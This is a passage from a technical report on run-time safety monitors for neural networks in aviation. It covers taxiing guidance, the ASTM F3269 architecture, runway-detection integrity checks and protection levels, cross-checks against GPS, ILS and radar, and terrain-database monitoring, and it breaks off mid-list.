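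If satellite navigation and conventional vision are both unavailable, the inertial monitor takes over. It integrates measured acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 1.5 metres in about 17 seconds, which is long enough for a controlled stop but not for a long taxi.

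The fourth monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those used in training. Cima and colleagues report that Cofer's team called it "not a trusted component" and did not use it to enforce safety. In Cofer's slides, it only helps to decide when the aircraft may resume after slowing or stopping. Cima and colleagues, by contrast, give such detectors a central role. Cofer's caution has some support in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, where Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

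### Errors that pass between the monitors

The monitors use different sensors, but exchanging positions makes them less independent. The system resets the GPS position using the vision monitor's estimate to remove accumulated GPS drift, and it starts the inertial monitor from the best GPS or vision estimate.

Suppose a knock has turned the camera slightly on its mount, so that the network and the vision monitor both place the aircraft one metre too far left. At the next reset, the GPS monitor takes on the same error. It will still detect further sideways movement, but it can no longer detect the one-metre error. A designer could limit the error introduced this way by rejecting any reset that shifts the GPS position by more than it could have drifted since the last reset.

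The monitor selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. This avoids the failure in the Perpignan accident, where two wrong readings outvoted a correct one, but it depends on each monitor estimating its own error correctly. If GPS fails and the video then freezes, the selector switches to the vision monitor, which keeps detecting a clear, steady line in the frozen image. The inertial sensors would detect the aircraft drifting away, but the design uses them only when both other monitors are unavailable.

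### Slowing and stopping

The selected estimate goes to a contingency manager, which issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The network guides the aircraft without interference while the aircraft is well inside the safe area. The manager intervenes if the aircraft's current position, or the position where it would stop if it braked now, is too close to the edge.

Simple geometry shows why the second calculation matters. If the aircraft is a distance *y* from the centreline and moving away from it at an angle θ, with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, it will stop at about

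*y*ₛ = *y* + (*v*²/2*a*) × sin θ.

At 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, with gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 41 metres to stop. At an angle of 3 degrees, it moves another 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs only 10 metres and moves 0.5 metres sideways. Slowing down often removes the danger without a full stop. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall.

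The formula assumes that the heading stays constant. If the network continues to steer while the aircraft brakes, the calculation must allow for the sharpest turn the network could command. Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that the resulting logic matches those specifications. The proof does not establish that the GPS velocity is accurate or that the brakes perform as assumed on a wet runway.

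### Runs with badly trained networks

To test the architecture, the team deliberately trained networks on incomplete data. They trained one only on morning images and tested it by having it guide a simulated aircraft at 16:00. They trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at 12:00. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. In the noon run, they slowed or stopped the aircraft because of its predicted cross-track error.

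The defect in these runs affected the network but not GPS or the conventional vision program. The runs therefore show that the architecture can contain a faulty network when the monitors do not share the cause of its errors. Runs with faded paint, a displaced camera or a wrong position reset would have tested shared causes of error. Cofer's presentation does not report the number of runs or unnecessary stops, so it does not show how well the design meets its second aim.

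DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the contractor SGT worked with Boeing to test the system, first in a simulator and then on a small aircraft. When the researchers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume. It also steered around obstacles it detected. DARPA does not credit these results to any one team's monitors or say how many runs there were. Its programme manager said that important work remained before anyone could use the technology in service.

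Manufacturers have since run larger trials. Boeing tested automatic taxiing with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, and intends pilots to monitor the system constantly, as they do an autopilot (Boeing, 2025). *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that the experimental system uses machine learning and that Boeing tested it in a project with EASA on the regulatory requirements. The agenda for EASA's AI conference calls the project BEACON (EASA, 2025). *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Airbus ended a three-year programme of AI-assisted ground operations after 500 hours on the tarmac. The number of hours does not show how often a monitor stopped an aircraft or should have stopped one.

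### Run-time assurance and ASTM F3269

Cofer's design follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for what engineers call run-time assurance. A simple, trusted part of the system watches a complex, untrusted part during operation and limits what it can do. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the later title refers to aircraft systems in general. The architecture has four parts:

- **The complex function** does the main job. Engineers do not have to trust it fully, and it may be a neural network.
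- **The safety monitor** checks whether the aircraft is approaching an unsafe condition.
- **The switch** takes control away from the complex function when the monitor detects such a condition.
- **The recovery function** returns the aircraft to a safe state.

In an appendix to the standard, a human pilot takes the place of the complex function, and the other three parts of the scheme keep the aircraft from flying into terrain. The trusted part can be much simpler than a full second channel because the recovery function does not need to do the same job as the function it replaces. In the taxiing system, for example, the brakes keep the aircraft on the runway without finding the centreline.

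Supporters also hope that developers could retrain the network without repeating the whole approval. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses the term "separation" for a safety argument that concerns the gate that admits or rejects the network's actions, regardless of which network is used. The paper also finds that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for separation. The taxiing example suggests how separation can fail. If engineers base the safety margins on how quickly one network usually drifts, the margins may be too small after retraining because the new network may drift faster. Margins based on the aircraft's maximum turning rate remain valid.

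*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report, sets stricter conditions than the basic scheme. The monitoring and recovery parts must be simpler than the function they protect, must not interfere with it harmfully, and must have at least as high a level of assurance. Whatever makes the function fail must not also disable the monitor. By that last condition, the vision monitor is a poor guard against obscured markings, and the GPS monitor is a good one as long as the vision monitor has not corrupted its position estimate.

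### The dispute over fallbacks

Cima and colleagues, writing for EASA and Daedalean, do not accept run-time assurance as a general solution, and EASA does not recognise the 2017 standard as a means of compliance. Daedalean develops vision networks for aircraft, so it has an interest in regulators accepting evidence about the network itself, but the objections still deserve an answer on their merits.

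They accept in their report that a simple system can brake a taxiing aircraft to a standstill. But a stationary aircraft may not be safe on a runway that other aircraft are using, and frequent stops would annoy controllers and other airlines. Stopping has no equivalent in flight, where finding a safe recovery may be the hardest part of the design.

Supporters can point to recoveries that work in flight. Brat and Pai cite Auto-GCAS, a system on military aircraft that warns of an imminent collision with the ground and flies the aircraft clear if the pilot does not react. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the safety functions ran independently of an untrusted autopilot and could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) appears from its title to be a more recent example. It concerns control barrier functions, which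 keep commands within safe limits, on the VISTA F-16 jet.

Cofer's team also applied its approach to collision avoidance in flight, pairing a network with a conventional backup planner (Cofer 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The system predicts the path each planner proposes and chooses one. The team's tests included a deliberately defective network. But both planners depend on the other aircraft's reported position, so the backup offers no protection if that position is wrong.

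These examples show that flight sometimes permits a safe fallback. Each uses a specific manoeuvre to avoid a specific danger, such as the ground or another aircraft. Brat and Pai require engineers to show that the recovery is safe from every state in which the monitor might start it. For a taxiing aircraft, the engineers have to consider positions, speeds and braking conditions. Near the ground in traffic, a climb that avoids one danger may lead into another, so Cima and colleagues are right that engineers can infer little about one function from the fallback for another.

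### Can the monitor be simpler than the network?

A monitor for runway incursions has to recognise vehicles and aircraft on the runway. Cima and colleagues argue that such a monitor may be as complex as the system it checks, and at least as hard to certify. If so, engineers would do better to put the effort into the original function. Cofer raised the same doubt in his 2020 slides. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

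The taxiing system's GPS monitor protects against leaving the runway by measuring the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which takes little processing. It gives no protection against collisions on the runway, because GPS cannot detect obstacles such as a parked fuel truck.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. To improve the monitor, they let it use the network's output, which run-time assurance normally forbids, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. In taxiing, for instance, a designer could let the network's output trigger an earlier stop but never cancel one that GPS had triggered. A wrong output could then cause an unnecessary stop but could not disable the protection against leaving the runway.

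*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a taxiing task to test a safety shield based on the network's own uncertainty. The paper divides the safe range of cross-track error into five intervals and the safe range of heading error into three. Instead of a single estimate, the system calculates a set of possible positions that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows only actions that are acceptable for all of them. The probability holds for images from the same conditions as the calibration data. The network and the shield both rely on the camera, so an unforeseen kind of glare could cause errors in both at once. Statistical consistency checks for landing, such as the one in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), have the same limit when every measurement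 comes from one image.

### What switching costs

Adding a monitor and a switch can also make the whole system harder to analyse. Cima and colleagues warn of unexpected interactions, and compare the failures at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to a failing architecture of this type. That comparison is loose, but the taxiing system has plausible problems too. Near a monitor's threshold, an aircraft might repeatedly slow down and speed up. A mistaken halt could leave it in the path of another aircraft.

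A monitor can stop the aircraft unnecessarily more often than it prevents a runway excursion. Suppose the network would steer the aircraft off the runway once in 10,000 taxi operations, and the monitor stops it unnecessarily once in 100. The monitor would then cause 100 unnecessary stops for every excursion it prevented. Whether it improves safety depends on where those stops happen and how dangerous they are.

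Supporters reply that engineers can analyse these hazards like any others. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) did so for a neural network that flies in formation, with run-time assurance to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Brat and Pai likewise require the safety assessment to include hazards that the monitor creates. Such analysis is a good answer to the charge that switching produces unknown behaviour, but it adds work that the simple four-box diagram does not suggest.

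### A perfect monitor and a poor network

Cima and colleagues point out that even a perfect monitor would not make the network perform well. If a network strays dangerously on one taxi operation in 20, a perfect monitor prevents every accident but interrupts one operation in 20. Cofer's command to slow the aircraft reduces the number of full stops, but only a better network reduces the number of interventions.

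Supporters may not dispute this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that run-time assurance is meant to stop the system from relying on a learned component once there is no longer enough evidence that the component is competent. That is a claim about safety, and it leaves availability to the network's developers.

The two sides now also agree more on how much evidence the network needs. In 2020, Cofer presented the architecture as a way to guarantee that a network's unexpected behaviour would not affect safety, because engineers could not yet assure the network itself. In *So You Want to Put a Neural Network on an Airplane…*, Cofer (2024) puts mathematical analysis of the network first, then uses the architecture to limit the unintended behaviour that remains. Brat and Pai state that engineers must still assure a function that run-time assurance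 monitors.

They still differ over credit. Cima and colleagues want a high assurance level for the network together with its tracking software and unfamiliar-image detector, and would not lower that level for a system with an F3269 architecture, although they leave the question of credit to future work. That position looks too strict for taxiing, where GPS measures the danger directly and the brakes can remove it. It is much easier to defend for obstacle detection, where the monitor would need its own vision system.

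## Runway detection for landing checked against other navigation sources

A taxiing aircraft can brake when its monitors reject the network's output, but an aircraft on final approach has to keep flying. It can climb away and try again if the rejection comes early enough and another attempt is more likely to succeed. Designers have therefore added several layers of checks to runway-detection networks. Some use a different sensor, while others only reuse the image the network has already processed.

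### From an image to a position

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe one such system in detail. They work for Daedalean, and the FAA sponsored the project. The system guides small aircraft towards paved runways in daylight with a single forward-facing camera. It works from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) before the threshold, the near end of the runway, to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres). It turns images into a position in five steps:

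1. The camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second. A first neural network finds runways in them, and ordinary software tracks each runway from image to image.
2. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around it and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. A second network estimates six numbers from this small image. Two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended. Three are angles that describe the runway's lines, and the last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold.
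4. A formula converts these numbers and the runway's true width into the aircraft's pose, which means its position and orientation together.
5. A filter combines successive poses with a model of how an aircraft moves, which smooths out much of the noise.

Six numbers are enough because a pose has three coordinates and three angles. The system needs the runway's width, which it gets from a database, because a narrow runway nearby and a wide one farther away can look identical to a single camera.

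In other designs, the network locates the runway's four corners in the image. Software then searches for the pose from which the real corners, whose coordinates are known, would appear closest to those locations. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against relying on corners alone because trees can hide them and a small error in locating one corner can greatly change the estimated altitude.

### What a few pixels cost in metres

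Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, simulate a camera whose dimensions suit a worked example. Its lens has a focal length of 25 millimetres and its pixels are 3.4 micrometres wide, so the focal length *f* is about 7,350 pixels. Their runway has a width *W* of 50 metres. If its threshold appears *w* pixels wide, the distance is

*Z* = *f* × *W* / *w*.

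At 2 km, the threshold should appear 184 pixels wide. If the network measures it as three pixels too narrow, the formula gives 2,033 metres, which is 33 metres too far. The same three-pixel mistake causes a distance error of 8 metres at 1 km and about 73 metres at 3 km, because the distance error grows with the square of the distance.

Sideways errors are much smaller if the system knows exactly where the camera is pointing. At 2 km, one pixel corresponds to 27 centimetres, so shifting the whole runway by three pixels in the image changes the estimated sideways position by only 0.8 metres. If the system doesn't know the camera's exact direction, it can confuse a turn with a sideways movement. Turning the camera by 0.1 degrees shifts the whole runway by about 13 pixels. Moving the aircraft 3.5 metres sideways shifts the near end by the same amount, but shifts the far end of a 3 km runway by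 only about 5 pixels. The system can distinguish the two only by comparing the shifts at each end, so small pixel errors can cause large position errors when it has to estimate orientation from the same image.

### How much harm a wrong position can do

Balduzzi and colleagues assess their system for displaying advice to a pilot who can see the runway and for steering an aircraft with no pilot involved.

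| Failure | Advice to a pilot | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance disappears with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance disappears without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong and the system detects it | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong and nothing detects it | Major | Catastrophic |
| The monitoring function stops working | Major | Catastrophic |

The guidance and monitoring functions therefore need level C in the first use and level A in the second. For the second use, the report calls for an independent monitor that cross-checks the guidance against other sensor data. EASA's current limits would also require a conventional level A channel alongside the network.

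In the first use, wrong guidance counts as only a major failure because the pilot is expected to notice it by looking outside. The pilot's eyes are therefore a second channel, but fog and glare can impair both the pilot's view and the camera's. The operating limits reduce this common-cause risk by requiring at least 4 km of visibility and the sun to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose a more heavily layered design for autonomous flight. Durand and Dubois worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their network finds the runway's corners, and the system checks its output in several ways:

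- The software discards any detection with a confidence score below 0.7.
- A health monitor checks whether the corners form a plausible runway, whether it is the expected one, and whether the position has suddenly jumped.
- Other software compares the position with the radio landing beam and with a combined GPS and inertial position.
- The systems that manage the mission and the vehicle apply their own checks.

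In their example hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues put the runway detector at level C and allow it to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. An incorrect aircraft location is a separate, hazardous failure, allowed only once in 10 million approaches. The level C argument depends on how well the outer layers keep a misplaced runway from causing an incorrect aircraft location. Durand and colleagues do not report how many wrong detections each layer catches, or how often several layers miss the same one.

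### The network's own confidence

The simplest check uses only the network's output. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, researchers from Stanford and Airbus trained networks to output a standard deviation with each coordinate of the runway's corners. Training penalises a network for making large errors when its standard deviation is small, and for outputting a larger standard deviation than its errors warrant. The researchers used LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images.

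The best network misplaced runway corners by 0.5 pixels on average, and two smaller networks misplaced them by 0.65 and 0.8. With a more conventional output stage, the same three networks had errors of 10.6, 2.5 and 1.5 pixels. These errors are measured in a reduced image 224 pixels across. If the software has to halve the original image twice to make a nearby runway fit, half a pixel in the reduced image is two pixels in the original.

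The stated uncertainties matched the actual errors well, although the researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The team tested this on randomly chosen held-out images, so the training data may have included other images of the same runways. The researchers warn that a network can report very low uncertainty and still make large errors when conditions differ from those in training.

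Balduzzi and colleagues estimate uncertainty partly by running four networks and measuring how much they disagree. The networks have the same architecture and were trained similarly, but from different starting weights. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that this is a weak form of dissimilarity. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would have to justify the claim that the four networks fail differently.

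On one runway in their validation data, the combined output of the four networks had a consistent bias, probably because of too little training data. The team left that runway out when it calculated error limits. Neither averaging the four networks nor filtering successive poses can remove such a bias.

The disagreement score does work well for separating runways from other objects, which is easier than recognising that the network has misplaced the edges of a real runway. To test this, the team collected false detections from real flights, in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway. With the chosen threshold, the check accepted about 96% of valid runway images, and almost 99% of the images it accepted were valid. The valid images it rejected mostly showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see.

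### Do the points fit the runway?

The next check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), comes from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. With a fifth, it can test whether all the measured distances are compatible with one position, which they usually aren't if one satellite's clock has jumped.

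The Stanford and Airbus team applied this idea to runway corners. Four corners have two image coordinates each, which gives eight measurements for the six unknowns of the pose. Two are left over for checking. The test works as follows:

1. The software finds the pose that best fits all four corners, giving less weight to corners with a larger stated uncertainty.
2. It calculates where the real corners would appear from that pose.
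3. It subtracts these positions from the network's estimates. The differences are the residuals.
4. It divides each residual by the stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
5. It rejects the whole set of corners if the sum is above a threshold.

The designer chooses the threshold based on an acceptable false-alarm rate. If the corner errors are independent and normally distributed with the stated uncertainties, the sum has a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The probability that the sum exceeds a threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/2), so a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires a *T* of about 23. If errors in successive images were independent, a system that applied this test to six images per second would still raise a false alarm in about one of every 185 approaches lasting 90 seconds each.

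One of the team's networks placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. No pose could fit both that estimate and the runway's known length, so the residuals were large. The researchers then simulated an error of the same size on all their validation images. The residual sums were clearly separated from those for the network's normal output.

However, an error of 184 metres is easy to detect. The test also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates from the network, because it rejects good images if the estimates are too small and accepts bad ones if they are too large.

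### How large an undetected error can be

A position can pass the test and still be wrong. Satellite navigation therefore adds a protection level, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability, even if the test has missed a fault. The system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft has to use another means of navigation.

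Bruvik and colleagues calculate protection levels for camera-based landing. For each direction, the formula is

PL = *g* × *λ* + *k* × *σ*.

The first term covers an undetected fault. The slope *g* is the position error per unit of residual, for the fault that moves the position most relative to its effect on the residuals. The factor *λ* is the size, in residual units, of the largest fault that the test could miss with more than an allowed probability. The second term covers ordinary noise, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the position estimate and *k* is the number of standard deviations needed for the required confidence.

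In their example, the total risk of an undetected error beyond the protection level is one in 100,000, divided equally between the two terms. They assume that each corner has a one in 10,000 probability of a fault, so about four images in 10,000 contain one. The fault term's share of the risk is five in a million, so the test can miss 1.25% of these faults. With the false-alarm rate given above, *λ* is about 7 and *k* is about 4.6.

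The resulting limits are wide. At 2 km from the runway, with noise of one pixel per coordinate, the protection level exceeded 700 metres along the approach path and was between 24 and 52 metres for the sideways and vertical positions. By comparison, the runway is 50 metres wide, and an aircraft on a 3-degree path is about 105 metres above the ground at that point.

Two changes greatly reduced the protection levels. When the simulation took the aircraft's orientation as known, for example from inertial sensors, the protection levels at 2 km fell to less than 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. The other change was adding points along the runway's edges. At 1 km, with orientation estimated from the image, this reduced the protection level along the path from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20 and less than 26 with 30.

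The gain from extra points is probably smaller in practice. The simulation added independent noise to each point, but a network that misplaces a runway edge is likely to misplace neighbouring points on it in the same direction.

### Why the corners are not separate sensors

RAIM relies on faults being rare and mostly independent. Satellites have separate clocks and transmitters, so a fault in one usually leaves the others unaffected. But the four runway corners are all detected by one network in one image from one camera, so a single fault can affect all four.

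Misreading one runway edge shifts the detected positions of two corners. Four corners provide only two spare measurements, so some errors in two corners fit another pose perfectly and leave no residual. Bruvik and colleagues therefore calculate protection levels for four corners against a fault in only one corner. Protection against two simultaneous faults needs at least five points.

The paper ignores faults in two or more corners because it assumes that corners fail independently. At one fault in 10,000 per corner, two or more of the four would fail together in about six images per 100 million, which is negligible beside a risk limit of one in 100,000. But if glare or a parallel taxiway misled the network about the whole runway in one image in 10,000, the probability of that event alone would be ten times the risk limit, and the formula could not give a valid protection level, however wide.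 Nobody has measured the real rate for a runway network, and the paper leaves this to future work.

The Stanford and Airbus team acknowledges the same weakness in its residual test. If the errors of all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a wrong pose exactly, and the test cannot detect the fault. The geometric check is still useful because it takes little computation and catches errors that distort the runway's shape, but a safety assessment should count it as part of the camera channel.

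### Comparison with GPS and inertial position

Satellite receivers and inertial sensors do not need to see the runway, so they are not affected by glare or by a road that looks like a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the camera's results with GPS after two test flights in Florida on 31 March 2021. The flights, in a Cessna 182 with a camera under its wing and FAA staff aboard, included 18 approaches, some to runways absent from the training data. On the first approach, the system began giving guidance at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS path most of the way. That angle corresponds to about 25 metres of height at the start of the guidance and about 8 metres at the end, when the aircraft is about 30 metres above the ground.

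GPS was not an ideal reference. The team assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres and corrected the GPS altitude afterwards with the altitude measured at touchdown. A comparator in flight cannot make that correction because the aircraft has not landed.

Several problems on these flights illustrate what a second position source could add:

- **A parallel runway.** On two approaches, the system detected several runways, the wrong one first, and failed to lock on to the target. Its uncertainty was high and it gave no guidance. GPS could have identified the right runway, if the two were farther apart than its own error.
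- **A river.** While cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway. A GPS position and a list of runways would rule this out.
- **A wrong width.** On one approach, the system slightly underestimated both distance and altitude because the database gave an inaccurate runway width. The comparison with GPS revealed this error, which was not in the image at all.
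- **Failing light.** In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. GPS could have provided a position there but no confirmation from the camera.

The flights did not test the unfamiliar-image detector, which the team had not finished and had switched off. They also included too few approaches to establish a failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule, even 18 perfect approaches would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in six. Supporting the target in Durand's example would take about 30,000 perfect approaches.

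A comparator's tolerance limits which errors it can catch. Suppose the ordinary sideways errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 metres for the satellite position and 4 metres for the camera's. The difference between the two positions then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres. To limit false alarms to one in 100,000 comparisons, the threshold has to be about 22 metres. If a fault then shifts the camera's position by 20 metres, the comparator misses it about two times in three. An error of that size is serious on a runway whose edge is 25 metres from its centreline. Better satellite positions would allow a tighter threshold.

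Designers also have to decide how much information the two channels may exchange. Balduzzi and colleagues kept inertial data out of the filter so that its output would depend only on images. That choice loosens the protection levels, which in Bruvik's results were roughly ten times tighter when the orientation was known. But if the camera channel takes its orientation from the same inertial unit that supports the satellite position, a fault in the unit can affect both. A separate inertial unit for each channel would avoid this but require more equipment.

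The camera channel can also depend on GPS in less obvious ways. In the Daedalean design, a rough satellite position helps select the runway and decide whether the aircraft is inside the permitted operating area. A false position could make the system reject a good image or search for the wrong runway. Interference with satellite navigation, which the next section covers, would then affect both channels.

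### Comparison with the radio landing beam

The instrument landing system (ILS) transmits radio signals from antennas beside the runway to mark the correct approach path. A receiver in the aircraft measures the aircraft's angle to the left or right of this path and its angle above or below. The Daedalean system outputs similar angles, so the two are fairly simple to compare once the software has allowed for their different reference points.

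The radio beam and the camera system have little in common. The beam works in fog and darkness, and it needs neither GPS nor a network. It also leads to one runway, so comparing the two would show if the camera system had locked on to a parallel one. Faults in the beam, such as distortion by a large aircraft near the antennas, do not affect the camera image.

However, comparing angles can miss an error in distance. If the database lists a 32-metre-wide runway as 31 metres wide, the camera system calculates a distance and a height that are both about 3% too small. Their ratio stays the same, so the angle of the approach path does too. On the Florida approach with the inaccurate width, the measured approach angle remained within the 0.3-degree corridor. Detecting such an error would require a comparison with GPS distance.

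The larger drawback is that most small airfields have no ILS. AIN (2019) reports that automatic landing with ILS works only at a limited number of runways, while camera guidance could work at any runway the aircraft can use. According to I-Connect007's *'Eyes' for the Autopilot*, automatic landing by satellite also needs ground equipment to transmit corrections. An operator who buys a camera system to land without ground equipment therefore cannot count on ILS as the second channel. Runways with ILS are still useful during development, because engineers can compare the camera with ILS on many approaches and collect cases where the camera was wrong.

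### Infrared and radar

A second sensor that observes the runway directly would work at airfields without a beam and during a GPS failure. An infrared camera and a radar offer quite different kinds of protection.

A thermal infrared camera can find a runway at night by its contrast with the surrounding grass, but this contrast may vanish around sunrise and sunset, when the two surfaces can reach the same temperature. Thick fog weakens infrared radiation as well as visible light. Like a visible-light camera, an infrared camera measures only directions, so it needs the runway's width to calculate distance. A wrong width in the database would cause the same percentage error in both cameras' distances.

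Radar measures distance directly, from the time its signal takes to return, and suitable wavelengths penetrate fog much better than light does. It measures direction poorly because its beam spreads. The width of the beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A radar at 94 gigahertz has a wavelength of 3.2 millimetres, so a 30-centimetre antenna produces a beam about 0.6 degrees wide, which covers 21 metres at 2 km. The camera in the earlier example measures sideways position to a fraction of a metre at that distance but measures range poorly.

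A comparator for camera and radar should therefore use separate tolerances for distance and direction. Radar could detect the 33-metre distance error from the three-pixel example, but it could not confirm that the aircraft was 5 metres left of the centreline unless its software located the runway's edges to within a small fraction of the beam's width.

Either sensor would probably need its own learned function to find the runway. The designer would then have to measure how often both channels err on the same approach, because camera and lidar errors were not independent in the road-vehicle data from Cao and colleagues, even though the two sensors work on different physical principles.

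### The runway survey, the calibration and the weather

The database can mislead several channels at once. The table applies the checks to four kinds of error.

| Error | Corner geometry | GPS | Radio beam | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network misplaces one corner | Usually detects it | Detects a large error | Detects a large error in angle | Detects a large error in distance |
| Network tracks a parallel runway | Misses it if the dimensions match | Detects it if the runways are far enough apart | Detects it | May repeat it |
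| Database gives the wrong width | May miss it | Detects a large error | Misses it | Detects a large error |
| Database gives an outdated landing point | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the beam leads to the new point | Misses it |

The situation in the last row could arise when construction work closes the first part of a runway. The camera and GPS may both measure the aircraft's position correctly and agree almost perfectly, while the software guides the aircraft to a landing point in the closed part.

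Camera calibration affects everything calculated from the image. If a knock turns the camera by 0.1 degrees, software that estimates orientation from the image treats the shift as a change in the aircraft's heading, and the runway corners still fit. If the orientation comes from inertial sensors, the software may turn part of the shift into a sideways position error of several metres at 2 km. The residual test then has some chance of detecting the error, because a real sideways movement would shift the near corners more than the far ones. A knock could turn two cameras on one bracket by the same angle, so a second camera would be more useful on a separate mounting.

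Weather mainly affects the sensors that rely on a view of the runway. Fog may hide the runway from the visible-light camera, the infrared camera and the pilot at the same time, while GPS, inertial sensors and the radio beam keep working. The comparator will rarely pass a wrong position in fog, since the camera channel will usually produce no position. But the system becomes unavailable, and if GPS has also failed, the aircraft may have no guidance for another approach.

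### Data for testing combined systems

Engineers cannot measure these joint failures with the usual runway datasets. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that LARD and similar datasets consist mainly of individual images, without matching inertial data or a continuous record of the aircraft's true position. Recording real approaches is expensive, and engineers cannot safely induce dangerous sensor faults during them.

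The simulator produces images from a pair of cameras, together with inertial measurements and the exact position at every moment. Researchers can vary the airport and the weather, and add sensor errors or inconsistent runway data. It is meant for work on approaches up to category III, which covers landings in the lowest visibility. It supplies known errors from which others could derive protection levels, but does not calculate those levels.

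Such a tool could show how a wrong width or a drifting inertial sensor affects two channels at once, but it can only include common causes that somebody thought to simulate. Zhu and colleagues also measure how closely the simulated scenes resemble real ones, but a close resemblance does not prove that a network makes the same errors on both.

### Airbus's research

*How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes an earlier stage of Airbus' work on camera-based landing, when its ATTOL project equipped an airliner test aircraft with sensors and computers to taxi, take off and land automatically. The Wayfinder team trained neural networks to find the runway because it considered handwritten image-processing rules too brittle for varied surroundings. The aim was to land almost anywhere without relying on navigation equipment at the airport.

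The more recent work with Stanford focuses on when to trust the result. A³, an Airbus research centre, funded the residual test of 2025 and the protection levels of August 2026, and one of its engineers co-wrote both papers. The protection levels have so far been calculated only for a simulated runway. Bruvik and colleagues plan to test the method on real images from LARD, measure how often a network misplaces individual points, and build the monitor into a complete navigation system that can exclude a faulty point and continue the approach.

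## Checking an aircraft's position against a terrain database

Cameras, radar and pilots all observe the ground as it is during the flight. A terrain database stores elevations that surveyors measured earlier, sometimes many years earlier. Glare, fog and darkness do not affect it. But it will not include a crane that went up last month, its points may be too far apart to capture a narrow ridge, and some of its heights may be wrong.

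The check also depends on the aircraft's position estimate, because the aircraft looks up the ground elevation at its estimated latitude and longitude. If that estimate is 5 km off, even an accurate database gives the elevation of a point 5 km away. A designer who counts the database as a second channel therefore has to count the position source as part of that channel.

Many airliners already carry a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map and calls "Pull up" if the ground ahead is too close. Synthetic vision systems use similar maps to draw the terrain on a cockpit display. Young, Harrah and Uijt de Haag explain in *Real-Time Integrity Monitoring of Stored Geo-Spatial Data Using Forward-Looking Remote Sensing Technology* that validating a whole database is impractical, so its level of integrity is usually unknown. This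 is one reason both systems have been limited to "advisory-only" use.

Daedalean's *Situational Awareness for Co-piloting and Autonomous Flight Control* (2022) describes a widely used terrain database with up to 900 metres between points and vertical errors of up to 650 metres. These figures are best treated as a rough worst case, because the company also gives the vertical error as 1,800 feet, which is only about 550 metres, and it sells a camera system that maps terrain in flight.

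### The Ohio University monitor

Researchers at Ohio University and NASA developed a way to check the map during flight. Uijt de Haag, Sayre and colleagues (2001), in *Flight Test Results of a Synthetic Vision Elevation Database Integrity Monitor*, describe a version that works in five steps:

1. A satellite receiver, corrected by a ground station, measures the aircraft's altitude above sea level.
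2. A radar altimeter, which times the echo of a radio signal from the ground, measures the height above the terrain.
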